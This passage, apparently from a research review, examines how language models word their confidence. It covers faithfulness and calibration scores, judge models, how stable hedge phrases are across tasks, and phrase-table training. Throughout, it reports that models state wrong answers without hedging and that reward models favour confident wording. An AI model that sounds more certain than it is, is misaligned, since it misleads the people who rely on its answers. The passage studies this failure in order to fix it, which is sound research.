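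To test the method on radiologists, Wang and colleagues collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital. Each pair came from a patient who had both scans within 12 hours. They treated the X-ray report as the forecast and the more detailed CT report as the truth. A language model extracted each condition and the phrase attached to it. In a sample the researchers labelled by hand, it was 97% accurate on X-ray reports and 91% accurate on CT reports.

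The radiologists were generally underconfident when they used weak phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used strong ones such as "likely". They also tended to be underconfident about atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and overconfident about infection. For fluid in the lungs, the method's advice was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may". Applying the replacements after the fact to reports that had not been used to derive them reduced both the calibration error and the Brier score. For atelectasis, the paper's main text recommends replacing "absent" with "may", which would correct underconfidence, but a caption says to replace "present", which would not.

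These results come from patients whose doctors ordered a CT scan soon after an X-ray, and those cases may have been less clear than usual. The CT reports also contained hedges, so the truth was sometimes uncertain. Nobody has yet tested whether radiologists would accept the advice or could follow it while dictating.

Wang and colleagues also applied the method to language models from 2024. They fitted the replacements on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The table shows results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The last column is the Brier score of a model that gives its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

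| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after | Brier with one fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The replacements removed most of the overconfidence, but the corrected phrases were only slightly more informative than using one well-chosen phrase for every answer. Any method that uses only the phrase has this limit, because it can't distinguish a correct "likely" answer from a wrong one. On science questions, GPT-4o and Claude were already well calibrated, and the replacements made their ECE slightly worse. Standard numerical corrections did about as well overall, but the replacement method has the advantage of keeping the output in words.

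### The faithfulness score

Calibration compares wording with the truth, while faithfulness compares it with the model's internal confidence. The score that Yona and colleagues introduced in 2024 is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |expressed confidence − internal confidence|

where the average is over the claims in an answer. Suppose a model flatly states that Barack Obama is a politician, and all its repeated answers agree. It adds, "I think he was born in 1961", which readers take to mean 60%, while 90% of its repeated answers agree. The gaps are 0 and 0.3, so the answer scores 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

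Averaging this score over many answers would overrate a model that is usually sure of itself. Suppose a model has 95% internal confidence in 90 answers and 15% in the other 10, and states all 100 as certain. Its average would be 0.87, even though it sounded certain about 10 answers that it mostly contradicts. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten levels of internal confidence, average the scores within each level, and give every level equal weight. This model's answers fall into only two levels, so it would get (0.95 + 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.55.

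If a model always sounds certain and has answers at all ten confidence levels, its score at each level equals its internal confidence there. These scores run evenly from about 0.05 to 0.95, so they average 0.5. Because such a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence, Yona and colleagues use 0.5 as the baseline.

However, a model can score above 0.5 without any such relation. These are the scores for some simple ways of wording answers, if internal confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1:

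| How the model words its answers | Average gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Matches its internal confidence | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always sounds 50% sure | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Picks any level from 0 to 1 at random | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always sounds certain | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sounds 10% sure when it is 90% sure, and so on | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sounds certain below 50% and certain of the opposite above it | 0.75 | 0.25 |

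A random level of confidence scores 0.5 only if the model picks between the two extremes, though Yona and colleagues also give 0.5 as the score for random confidence in general. Eikema and colleagues describe 0.5 as the worst case for wording unrelated to confidence and 0 as complete reversal, but when all ten levels are in use, complete reversal scores 0.5, and no model can then score much below 0.25. A score of 0.5 is therefore good evidence of no relation only if the model nearly always sounds certain. A score around 0.7 could come from real but imperfect faithfulness or from hedging everything moderately. To tell which, a researcher has to check the correlation between wording and internal confidence.

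Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about films, books and people, and on questions that users had typed into a search engine. The models nearly always sounded certain. With an ordinary prompt, they never hedged, even when their repeated answers conflicted, and they scored 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain helped only a little, and most scores were still between 0.51 and 0.63.

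The best result was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on the first set of questions. Wording every answer as 50% sure would have scored higher. Adding worked examples to the prompt brought Gemini Ultra back down to 0.53. Plots of two of the best combinations showed only a weak correlation between wording and confidence. The models hedged some answers in which they had high confidence and stated some low-confidence answers flatly. Those models are now old, but *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found in 2026 that newer ones still do not reliably tie phrases to distinct levels of confidence.

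### Letting a model judge the wording

Both kinds of score require a number for how confident an answer sounds. If the model picks from a fixed list of phrases, a table can assign a number to each one. A table isn't enough for a sentence such as "if memory serves, it may have been Elmo", so researchers usually have a second language model rate how confident the sentence sounds. The accuracy of the score then depends on the accuracy of those ratings.

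Yona and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini Ultra, by rewriting 100 answers to include phrases from the survey *Perception of Probability Words*. The judge's average score for each phrase generally agreed with the middle half of people's answers in the survey. But the survey covers only about 18 phrases, and its 123 participants, mostly students, rated each phrase by itself, not in the sentences that the judge scored.

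*MetaFaith* ran a similar check, comparing several judges with the same survey on 300 rewritten answers, and the 2024 scoring setup did much worse. Its scores had a correlation of 0.21 with people's average ratings and a rank correlation of only 0.06. *MetaFaith* did not test Gemini Ultra as a judge, so a different judging model may explain part of the discrepancy. The best new combination of judge and prompt reached a correlation of 0.67 and a rank correlation of 0.64. It may do slightly worse on new text, because the researchers picked it for its agreement with these ratings.

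For longer passages, MetaFaith tested its judge on 800 texts from *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024). The texts included newspaper comments, online arguments and scientific statements, and 14 people had rated them for assertiveness. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with the average rating. Individual raters' correlations with that average were around 0.7, so the judge did about as well as one trained person. But assertiveness isn't the same as probability, since a text can argue forcefully that something is only 60% likely.

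Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge's numbers are right. A judge that rates everything 15 points too high can still correlate perfectly with human ratings, but its error would make the ECE inaccurate. To measure the size of such errors, Tao and colleagues had GPT-5 and three other models write answers at five levels of confidence, and collected ratings from paid online workers. With the 2024 instructions, GPT-5 as judge had a mean squared error of 278, or a typical error of about 17 points. Simpler instructions reduced the typical error to about 14 points, and a small model trained on human ratings had a typical error of about 7. The pooled averages for "likely" and "very likely" are only 19 points apart, so a judge with a typical error of 17 points will often confuse them.

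Tao and colleagues' test probably makes people look more unanimous than they are. They began with 50,000 ratings of 10,000 sentences. They identified the workers who had reliably rated refusals 0, and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of those workers' average for the confidence level the sentence was written to express. This left 12,762 ratings, about a quarter of the total. If the other workers had rated like the trusted ones, and the ratings followed a bell curve, about two-thirds would have remained. Some of the discarded ratings were surely careless, but others must have come from people who understood the sentence differently. The final test kept the 1,622 sentences with at least three remaining ratings, and only 64 of them were written to sound highly confident. The small trained model also had an advantage because it learned from ratings filtered the same way.

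*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* reports a rank correlation of 0.85 between these human ratings and the combined judgments of three small models. The judges' prompt included human ratings from the same research team, which probably raised the correlation. The paper also uses the spread of nine scores, three from each judge, to represent disagreement among readers. It compares only the scores' averages with human ratings, and the filtered ratings couldn't validate the spread anyway.

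Eikema and colleagues found a still higher rank correlation, 0.92, between GPT-5's scores and 100 labels that they had assigned themselves using a published table of phrases and probabilities. This is good evidence that GPT-5 can apply the table, but it doesn't show what a reader who has never seen the table would infer.

These checks support using a good judge to compare how confident two models sound on average. They give much weaker support for assuming that when a judge rates a statement at 70%, readers also take it to mean 70%. Few of them test whether the judge's knowledge of the facts affects its ratings.

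### What an evaluation should report

A reader of an evaluation can judge its scores only if it includes the following:

- **The phrase table.** This means the number or distribution for each phrase, who supplied it and in what context, and the values for flat statements and refusals.
- **Counts for each phrase.** With the number of claims and the number of true ones, anyone can recalculate the ECE using a different table. Eight points and 13 points would then be two views of one result instead of a contradiction.
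- **Discrimination as well as calibration.** An ECE needs an AUROC or something similar beside it, and both need margins of error.
- **The score of a model that always uses the same phrase.** The most useful comparison is with the single phrase that scores best. For the faithfulness score, that phrase is one that readers take to mean about 50%.
- **Unanswered questions.** In Yona and colleagues' experiment, about 1% of answers were refusals with the ordinary prompt and 10% with the prompt that asked for hedges. Leaving them out means that two prompts are scored on different questions.
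- **The estimate of internal confidence.** A faithfulness score depends on how many answers the researchers sampled, with what settings, and how many claims fell into each of the ten confidence levels.
- **The judge's errors.** These include its average error in points on text like the text it will score, the spread of human ratings for that text, and a test with the same wording attached to true and false claims.

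Researchers can avoid the phrase table by asking people to make forecasts after reading the answers, then scoring those forecasts. This costs more, but it directly measures how readers interpret the answers, which the table and the judge can only estimate.

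## Whether models choose phrases that match their confidence

A model's faithfulness score is lower when readers would take its phrases to mean something other than its internal confidence. A model with a low score might still use its phrases consistently. For example, if it wrote "perhaps" whenever its internal confidence was about 80%, and only then, anyone who knew this could infer the 80% from the word.

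### The confidence behind each phrase

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan looked for such codes in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to hedge precisely, with at most one likelihood phrase per sentence, and estimated the internal confidence in each sentence from 20 further answers. They then averaged it over all the sentences that contained a given phrase:

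M(E) = [conf(s₁) + conf(s₂) + … + conf(sₙ)] ÷ n

Here E is the phrase, s₁ to sₙ are the n sentences that contain it, and conf(s) is the model's internal confidence in sentence s. Each model gets a separate value for each phrase on each set of questions. The value does not depend on whether the answers are true.

Suppose a model uses "likely" in four answers about films, with internal confidences of 90%, 60%, 80% and 50%. In its film answers, "likely" then stands for the average, 70%. If the model uses "likely" in two new film answers with confidences of 80% and 50%, these differ from 70% by 10 and 20 points, an average error of 15 points. If "likely" stands for 95% in the model's science answers, using that value for the two new film answers gives an average error of 30 points.

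Liu and Cohan calculated both kinds of error. They also checked whether a model's phrases came in the same order of confidence on different sets of questions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These are the results for five models:

| Model | Error within a task | Error across tasks | Agreement on order | Agreement without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 points | 26 points | 0.83 | 0.33 |
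| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 points | 12 points | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 points | 22 points | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11 points | 13 points | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 points | 21 points | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Within one task, the meanings hold fairly well. Across tasks they drift, and GPT-5's error more than doubles. Qwen3 32B looks steadier on average, but its individual phrases still move a long way:

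| Phrase | Hard trivia | Films, books and people | Sentence comparison | School science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 58% | 66% | 87% | 96% |
| Likely | 57% | 63% | 82% | 96% |
| Might | 61% | 55% | 55% | 86% |
| Possibly | 50% | 50% | 46% | 86% |

A program that learned from the trivia questions that "likely" means 57% would be off by 39 points on the school science questions. Some of the shift may come from the measurement, because the science questions offer four options, and answers picked from a short list agree more easily than free-form ones. But if a model used its phrases consistently, easier questions should lead it to write "almost certain" more often, not raise the confidence behind "likely" to 96%.

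GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B tended to use the same phrase to express more confidence on tasks where they were more accurate, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.66. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) had found the same pattern when it measured the confidence of each phrase by the accuracy of the answers that contained it.

Most phrases also correspond to similar levels of confidence. On the hard trivia, Qwen3 32B's "probably", "likely", "presumably", "apparently" and "might" all correspond to between 56% and 61% confidence, with "might" the highest. The confidence behind individual sentences varies by about 15 points around each of these values, so even a reader who knew the values exactly could learn almost nothing from which of the five words the model chose.

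This closeness also makes some of the small errors less impressive. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest error across tasks, but the standard deviation of its phrase values is only 8% of their mean. If every phrase stands for nearly the same confidence, each one will predict the confidence in the next sentence fairly well without conveying much.

For most of these models, the agreement on order also depends heavily on unhedged sentences, because Liu and Cohan treated the absence of a hedge as one more phrase in the ranking. When they left it out, agreement for Qwen3 32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, though it rose for Llama 3.3 70B and barely changed for the small Qwen3 1.7B. Most of the models therefore distinguish hedged sentences from unhedged ones much more consistently than they distinguish one hedge from another. People agree more on the order of likelihood phrases than on their numbers, so most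 of these models lack what human speakers agree on most.

In individual answers, GPT-5's wording can be a poor match for its internal confidence. It wrote "It was likely Brent" even though none of its further answers disagreed. It put "I'm not completely sure" before the names of the writers of the first episode of *Lost* with an internal confidence of 80%, although that phrase corresponded to only 26% on average. It also wrote that colder oceans are "often" more hostile to algae with an internal confidence of 25%, while "often" usually corresponded to 89%. This last example is less convincing because "often" describes how frequently something happens, not how sure the model is of its claim. Such words probably make the measured meanings look somewhat less stable than those of true hedges.

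The values also depend on how researchers estimate internal confidence. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied three methods to the same written reasoning. One used the model's internal activity, another used the probabilities it assigned to possible next words, and the third checked whether ten fresh continuations agreed with each step. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the average estimates were 81%, 69% and 76%, respectively. Anyone trying to learn how much confidence each of a model's phrases conveys would first have to choose which estimate to use.

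Gani and colleagues also compared two models with versions of the same models trained to reason at length. Reasoning training alone produced no clear improvement in how well the models' wording matched their internal confidence. Prompts that had helped ordinary models mostly failed to help reasoning models.

### Predicting correct answers from the human meanings

A model's phrases could be poor guides to its internal confidence and still help separate right answers from wrong ones. Duan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.1. They put a list of likelihood phrases in the prompt, told the models to use some in each answer, and scored each answer with the pooled human averages for its phrases. They calculated the AUROC of these scores.

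The human values did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. On GPT-4o's science answers, they beat two standard methods, one based on word probabilities and one on repeated answers, by about 5 points of AUROC. The exception was GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41 and wrong answers tended to have slightly stronger wording than correct ones.

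These results are compatible with Liu and Cohan's. AUROC can be above 0.5 as long as correct answers tend to get stronger wording than incorrect ones, even if a given phrase doesn't always express the same level of confidence.

### Fitting a table to the model's record

Duan and colleagues then replaced the human values with values learned from each model's own successes and failures. A fitted scale follows what readers understand, but this table follows how often the model is right. The method has four steps:

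1. Collect a model's answers to 300 questions from each set, list the phrases in each answer, and mark it right or wrong.
2. Give each phrase a value between 0 and 1. The confidence of an answer, c, is the average of the values of its phrases.
3. Adjust the values to make the total penalty as small as possible. A right answer costs −log(c) and a wrong one costs −log(1 − c), so a confident wrong answer costs the most.
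4. Add a small penalty when phrases with similar wording have different values, so that a rare phrase can borrow from a common one.

Without the fourth step, and with only one phrase per answer, the best value for a phrase is its success rate. If "likely" appears in 40 answers and 26 are right, the penalty is smallest when its value is 26 ÷ 40, or 65%. The more elaborate calculation is needed because some answers contain several phrases.

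The fourth step measures the similarity of two phrases by the short sequences they share. If these are sequences of three letters, as they almost have to be for phrases of one or two words, "likely" is more similar to "unlikely" (0.67) than to "very likely" (0.44). The penalty is weak enough for plentiful data to override it, but a rarely used "unlikely" could still get a value too close to that of "likely".

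The fitted table raised GPT-4o's AUROC in mathematics from 0.41 to about 0.6. It needs only one answer per question but matched some methods that need several. Tables fitted to one model also worked on other models' science answers, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72, so the models' wording has some patterns in common.

The values themselves are harder to believe. These are the ones for GPT-4o's science answers:

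| Phrase | People's average | Fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 92% | 100% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Sure | 83% | 84% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

Duan and colleagues take the differences as evidence that GPT-4o uses these phrases differently from people, but too little data more plausibly explains the extreme values. Eight expressions, including "very likely", "because" and "can", have exactly the same fitted value, which suggests that each rests on very few answers. The table for GPT-3.5 Turbo's medical answers assigns 99.7% to "likely" and 0.8% to "highly likely", even though "highly likely" should mean a higher probability. The fitted table as a whole can still be better at ranking answers even if many of its entries are unreliable.

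### A better table for software leaves readers where they were

Suppose the value for "almost certain" is sound, and a model's "almost certain" answers are right 68% of the time. A hospital's software could read the phrase as 68% and send those answers to a doctor for checking. A patient who reads the same answer will still take "almost certain" to mean about 92%, because fitting the table changes only how the software decodes the phrase. To help the patient, a developer has to change the wording, for instance by having the model write "likely", which readers take to mean 66%.

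Readers might learn a model's habits from experience. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) describes a game with 50 questions about obscure capital cities. On each question, people saw an assistant's answer, decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up later, and then found out whether they had chosen well. When the assistant sounded sure only about correct answers, people chose well 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. Even on the questions where the assistant's wording was reliable, this group chose well only 86% of the time.

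People adjust to a model's record, but a few early errors can distort what they learn. Few users of a real chatbot get immediate feedback on 50 answers in a row. If the confidence behind each phrase also varies between tasks, what a user learns from trivia will be a poor guide to the same model's answers about science.

Software may be able to predict whether an answer is correct without relying on its hedges. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a program that makes this prediction from the answer's text. Deleting every hedge changed the program's AUROC by less than 0.002, and inserting hedges lowered it by less than 0.02. A program's success at spotting wrong answers therefore doesn't show that the hedges in those answers would help a person.

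### What recent models do without being told to hedge

Liu and Cohan, like Duan and colleagues, instructed their models to express uncertainty. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) instead asked only for accurate and concise answers. They put 142 factual questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, in May 2026.

The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge. They hedged the other 24.7%, compared with 11.1% of their correct answers, so hedging distinguished wrong answers from correct ones only weakly (AUROC 0.56). Gemma 4 31B left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, and Nemotron 3 Super left 83%. The request for concise answers may have discouraged hedging. The raters also counted only expressions such as "I think" and "might" as hedges and treated "likely" and "generally" as plain statements, so the share of wrong answers with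 no likelihood phrase of any kind is at most 75.3%.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail, or declined to answer, about a third of the time. When they did answer, they were wrong 52% of the time. They hedged 27% of those wrong answers, compared with 22% when the question was complete, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 6% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned an assumption or the missing detail. Some of the shortened questions still strongly suggested one answer, but many did not, and the models' wording seldom showed that they were guessing.

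Unhedged errors matter because readers tend to rely on plain statements. In a separate test in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people who saw only the opening words of Marvin's answers relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on expressions of certainty.

The newest closed models in these experiments are GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later ones may behave differently.

### How training could discourage hedging

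Developers first train a base model to predict text, then tune it to give helpful answers, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers they prefer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more common. If the reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, training will make hedges rarer, even if nobody intended it.

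Comparisons of models before and after tuning fit this account. *Relying on the Unreliable* compared three early OpenAI models at different stages of training. The base model and the one tuned only on example answers expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF model expressed certainty more often. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) also reports that models were overconfident on five sets of questions after RLHF.

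Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The average calibration error was 0.19 for base models and 0.29 for tuned ones. The base models saw two worked examples while the tuned ones got written instructions, so the prompts may explain part of the gap. The models also gave their ratings as numbers, so the results may not apply to phrases.

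The bias could begin with the people who compare the answers. In the preference data that *Relying on the Unreliable* examined, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.0% of rejected texts and 4.5% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, so people seem to have disliked hedging without favouring emphasis. But the differences are small, and the hedged answers may have been worse in other ways. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) also gives reason to question a human bias against hedging, because its human judges, who were checking whether answers were correct, were not swayed by hedges. People may penalise hedges mainly when they can't tell whether an answer is right and so judge it by how confident it sounds.

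The evidence about reward models is stronger, because researchers can change the wording and leave the answer alone. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested one reward model on openings such as "I think it's", with no answer attached. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested that model and four newer ones on complete answers, with and without a prefix such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". All five scored wrong answers higher without the hedge, although a sensible reward model would do the opposite. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

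Language models that act as judges can have the same bias. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Llama 3 8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they contained no hedge and 48% when they contained one, even though it was given the reference answer. The larger Llama 3 70B's acceptance rate dropped only from 95% to 92%, so using better judges may remove much of this problem.

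Another proposed cause is grading by accuracy alone. Sadi and colleagues cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that such grading rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, so a model that always guesses gets the best score. This explains why models guess, but not why their guesses sound certain, because a grader that looked only at the answer would give "possibly Elmo" the same mark as "Elmo". A bias against hedges, like the one in the reward models, would explain why models leave out "possibly".

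*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looks for the cause of overconfidence inside the models. Adjusting only ten internal components made the models' stated confidence much better calibrated, so a small part of the network accounts for much of their overconfidence. The experiment covered only tuned models, so it can't show whether tuning created this mechanism or strengthened one already in the base model.

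## Training models with a table of phrases and probabilities

Training can discourage hedging, but it can also teach a model to hedge. In most methods, a program estimates the model's confidence in an answer, looks up a matching phrase in a table, and adds the phrase to the answer. The developer then trains the model on thousands of these answers, or runs the same steps each time someone asks a question. How well this works for readers depends on what the confidence estimate measures and where the table's values come from.

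### Confidence labels for arithmetic

Lin and colleagues tried an early form of this method in 2022 with OpenAI's GPT-3. They wrote 21 kinds of arithmetic task, such as adding, rounding and finding remainders, and split them into sub-tasks by number of digits and number format. GPT-3 answered 100 questions from each sub-task, and the share it got right became the confidence label for all 100 answers. Depending on the version, the label was a percentage or one of five words, such as "lowest", "medium" and "highest", each covering 20 percentage points. If GPT-3 got 47 of 100 three-digit subtractions right, for example, all 100 answers would be labelled "47%" or "medium".

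After training on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, GPT-3 wrote an answer followed by a confidence label. Lin and colleagues then tested it on two new kinds of question. One kind had several correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 208. These were much easier for GPT-3 than the training questions, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21%. The other kind involved multiplication and division. The table compares the trained model's percentages with a baseline that gives every answer the same confidence, chosen to suit the training questions. Lower is better in every column.

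| Source of confidence | Several correct answers: Brier score | Average gap | Multiplication and division: Brier score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.22 | 16 points | 0.16 | 19 points |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.34 | 31 points | 0.15 | 9 points |

Training helped a lot on the first set, although the model was still underconfident. On the second set, its average gap between confidence and accuracy was about twice the gap from using a single fixed number as the confidence. Lin and colleagues report that words and percentages performed similarly.

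The labels limit what the model can learn because each one describes a type of question. A correct "10 × 10 = 100" could be labelled doubtful just because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. GPT-3 also did slightly better when the five categories had meaningless names than when they had names like "lowest". Training can therefore attach a probability to almost any name, even one whose ordinary meaning doesn't fit. But readers have only the ordinary meaning to go by, and Lin and colleagues did not ask readers what "medium" meant to them.

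### Hedges built from repeated answers

Eikema and colleagues put the phrase inside the answer and based it on the model's internal confidence instead of its accuracy. They used 5,654 questions from PopQA, a set of hard trivia about films, books and people, and prepared the training data in five steps:

1. The model answers each question ten times.
2. A program splits each answer into separate claims. Eikema and colleagues skipped this step because at least 98% of the answers contained only one.
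3. A small language model checks each answer against the other nine. The share that don't contradict it is the confidence.
4. The table gives the phrase for that confidence.
5. A second language model works the phrase into the sentence, as in "It is very likely that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*." In a cheaper version, a template adds "It is very likely" after the answer.

They then trained the original model on the hedged answers, which they balanced so that every level of confidence was well represented. Nobody had to mark any answer right or wrong. Preparing the data took 15 hours and training took about two and a half, on a single graphics processor.

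The training is meant to add hedges without changing how often the model gives each answer. If the model named Elmo in 45% of its answers before training, it should still do so in about 45% afterwards, but with a suitable hedge. To check this, Eikema and colleagues compared 20 answers per question from before and after training. The mix of answers changed little, and with the template that needs less compute, it changed less than when they only reworded the original model's prompt.

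The probability for each phrase comes from Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis of how people interpret such phrases. The last column of the table below shows how often one trained model, OLMo2 13B, used each phrase when answering 932 new PopQA questions.

| Internal confidence | Phrase | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | Impossible | 34% |
| 10–20% | Almost impossible | 20% |
| 20–30% | Unlikely | 3% |
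| 30–40% | Somewhat doubtful | 16% |
| 40–55% | Possible | 7% |
| 55–70% | Likely | 6% |
| 70–80% | Quite likely | 3% |
| 80–90% | Very likely | 8% |
| 90–100% | Certain | 2% |

### One answer at 45%

Suppose a model answers that Elmo pushed Big Bird, and 9 of 20 further answers are consistent with that. Its internal confidence is 45%, which the table turns into "possible", so the reader sees "It is possible that Elmo pushed Big Bird." (With only nine other answers, as in the training data, the nearest available value is four in nine, or 44%, which gets the same phrase.)

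This is almost perfect when measured against the pooled human average of 46%, but readers disagree widely about what the word means. If half of them take it to mean 20% and the other half 60%, they are wrong by 20 points on average.

"The odds are about even" would have been a better choice. Readers usually take it to mean 50%, which is 5 points too high, but they agree so closely that few would be off by much more than that. A table of averages alone doesn't show how widely readings of each phrase vary. Developers need to know this too, because they should choose the phrase that leaves individual readers closest to the model's confidence.

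### Calling your own answer impossible

The phrases for the lowest levels of confidence are harder to justify. The table assigns "impossible" to confidences of 0–10%, but in a sentence the word means that something can't be true, whereas the model has only failed to repeat its answer. The word's average of 7% in Vogel and colleagues' meta-analysis falls within that range, probably because people are reluctant to answer 0% when asked about the word alone. The pooled list puts it at 0%. "Almost impossible" has a similar problem, because its pooled average of 8% is below the 10–20% that the table assigns to it.

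The negative phrasing can also mislead readers. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained OLMo2 13B answered that Bryan Elsley was unlikely to have directed it. Its other answers named Roger Michell, David Burrows and Penny Marshall, all with negative hedges. Someone who asks for the director and is told only who probably didn't direct it may reasonably conclude that the model knows who did. "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley" would convey the same low confidence without suggesting that the model had ruled anyone out.

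This affects most of the answers. The model gave 73% of its answers one of the four negative phrases, and it labeled more than half impossible or almost impossible. PopQA is unusually hard, and the model got only 22% of the questions right, so easier questions would produce fewer negative phrases. But a table for real users still needs wording for a weak guess, or a rule for when to give no name.

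### Faithfulness and accuracy after training

These results are for OLMo2 13B. Natural Questions contains questions that people typed into a search engine, and TriviaQA contains general trivia. The model was not trained on either dataset.

| Version | Faithfulness: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Accuracy: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
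| Original, asked to hedge | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| Trained, hedge worked in | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| Trained, hedge added after | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |

Among the models trained on the phrase table above, OLMo2 7B had the best score on PopQA, 0.79, and Tülu3 8B reached 0.71. These gains look less impressive because a model whose confidence is spread evenly over the scale can score 0.75 by sounding 50% sure of everything. OLMo2 13B, however, was clearly not using that strategy. It would have scored about 0.63 if it had assigned the same mix of phrases at random, so its phrases must have followed its confidence to a considerable degree. On 94 of the 932 questions, training made the wording less faithful. The largest drops came where the model was highly confident and a flat statement would have been fine.

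Accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 3.6 points compared with the original model and its ordinary prompt. The drop was larger, up to 6.9 points, compared with the original model prompted to hedge, which is what a developer would otherwise use. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if it contained the right name anywhere. A longer hedged answer that mentioned two candidates therefore had a better chance of being counted as correct. The rule also counts "it is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" as correct if he did direct it.

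Eikema and colleagues also tried a second table, which ran from "highly improbable" through "maybe" to "definite", and a mixture that switched between the two tables at random. Both scored 0.80, slightly better than the first table. A version that output a number instead of a phrase scored 0.81. A model can learn one reasonable table about as easily as another, so developers can choose phrases to suit their readers.

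When Eikema and colleagues changed the table, they also put the new phrases into the instructions for GPT-5, which judged the wording. A high score therefore means that the model applied the table it was taught. The score doesn't measure whether the table matches how readers interpret the phrases.

The transfer tests were fairly easy because they also used short factual questions. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same training to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested them on ten sets of questions, including competition mathematics and science exams. Their faithfulness scores averaged 0.66 and 0.67, up from 0.60 and 0.54 before training but well below the scores on trivia. Liu and colleagues used a revised score that doesn't penalise a model for having no answers at some levels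 of confidence, so their figures aren't exactly comparable with the trivia scores.

The fixed sentence pattern also sometimes failed. When asked who produced the film *Compliance*, the trained Llama model wrote that it was "quite likely" that the producer "is unknown to me".

### Training the number first

Liu and colleagues first train a model to put a confidence score between 0 and 1 after each sentence. Another model then replaces the scores with words.

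The first stage uses reinforcement learning. The model writes 32 answers to a question, and a program compares each sentence's stated confidence with the model's internal confidence, estimated from repeated answers. For stated confidences c₁ to cₙ and internal confidences g₁ to gₙ, the faithfulness reward is

r = average of 1 − (cᵢ − gᵢ)².

This reward has a weight of 12. The rewards for answering correctly, matching confidence with accuracy, and following the format have smaller weights. If the model writes 70% when its internal confidence is 40%, it loses 12 × 0.3², or about 1.1 points, which is roughly what it loses for a wrong answer. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that score above the group's average.

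What is new is an extra weight for answers whose quality the model judged well. After each answer, the model estimates how well its stated confidence matched its internal confidence, from 0 to 1. The true value is the share of sentences in which the two were less than 10 points apart. The quality of this self-judgment is

Z = 1 − (estimated match − true match)².

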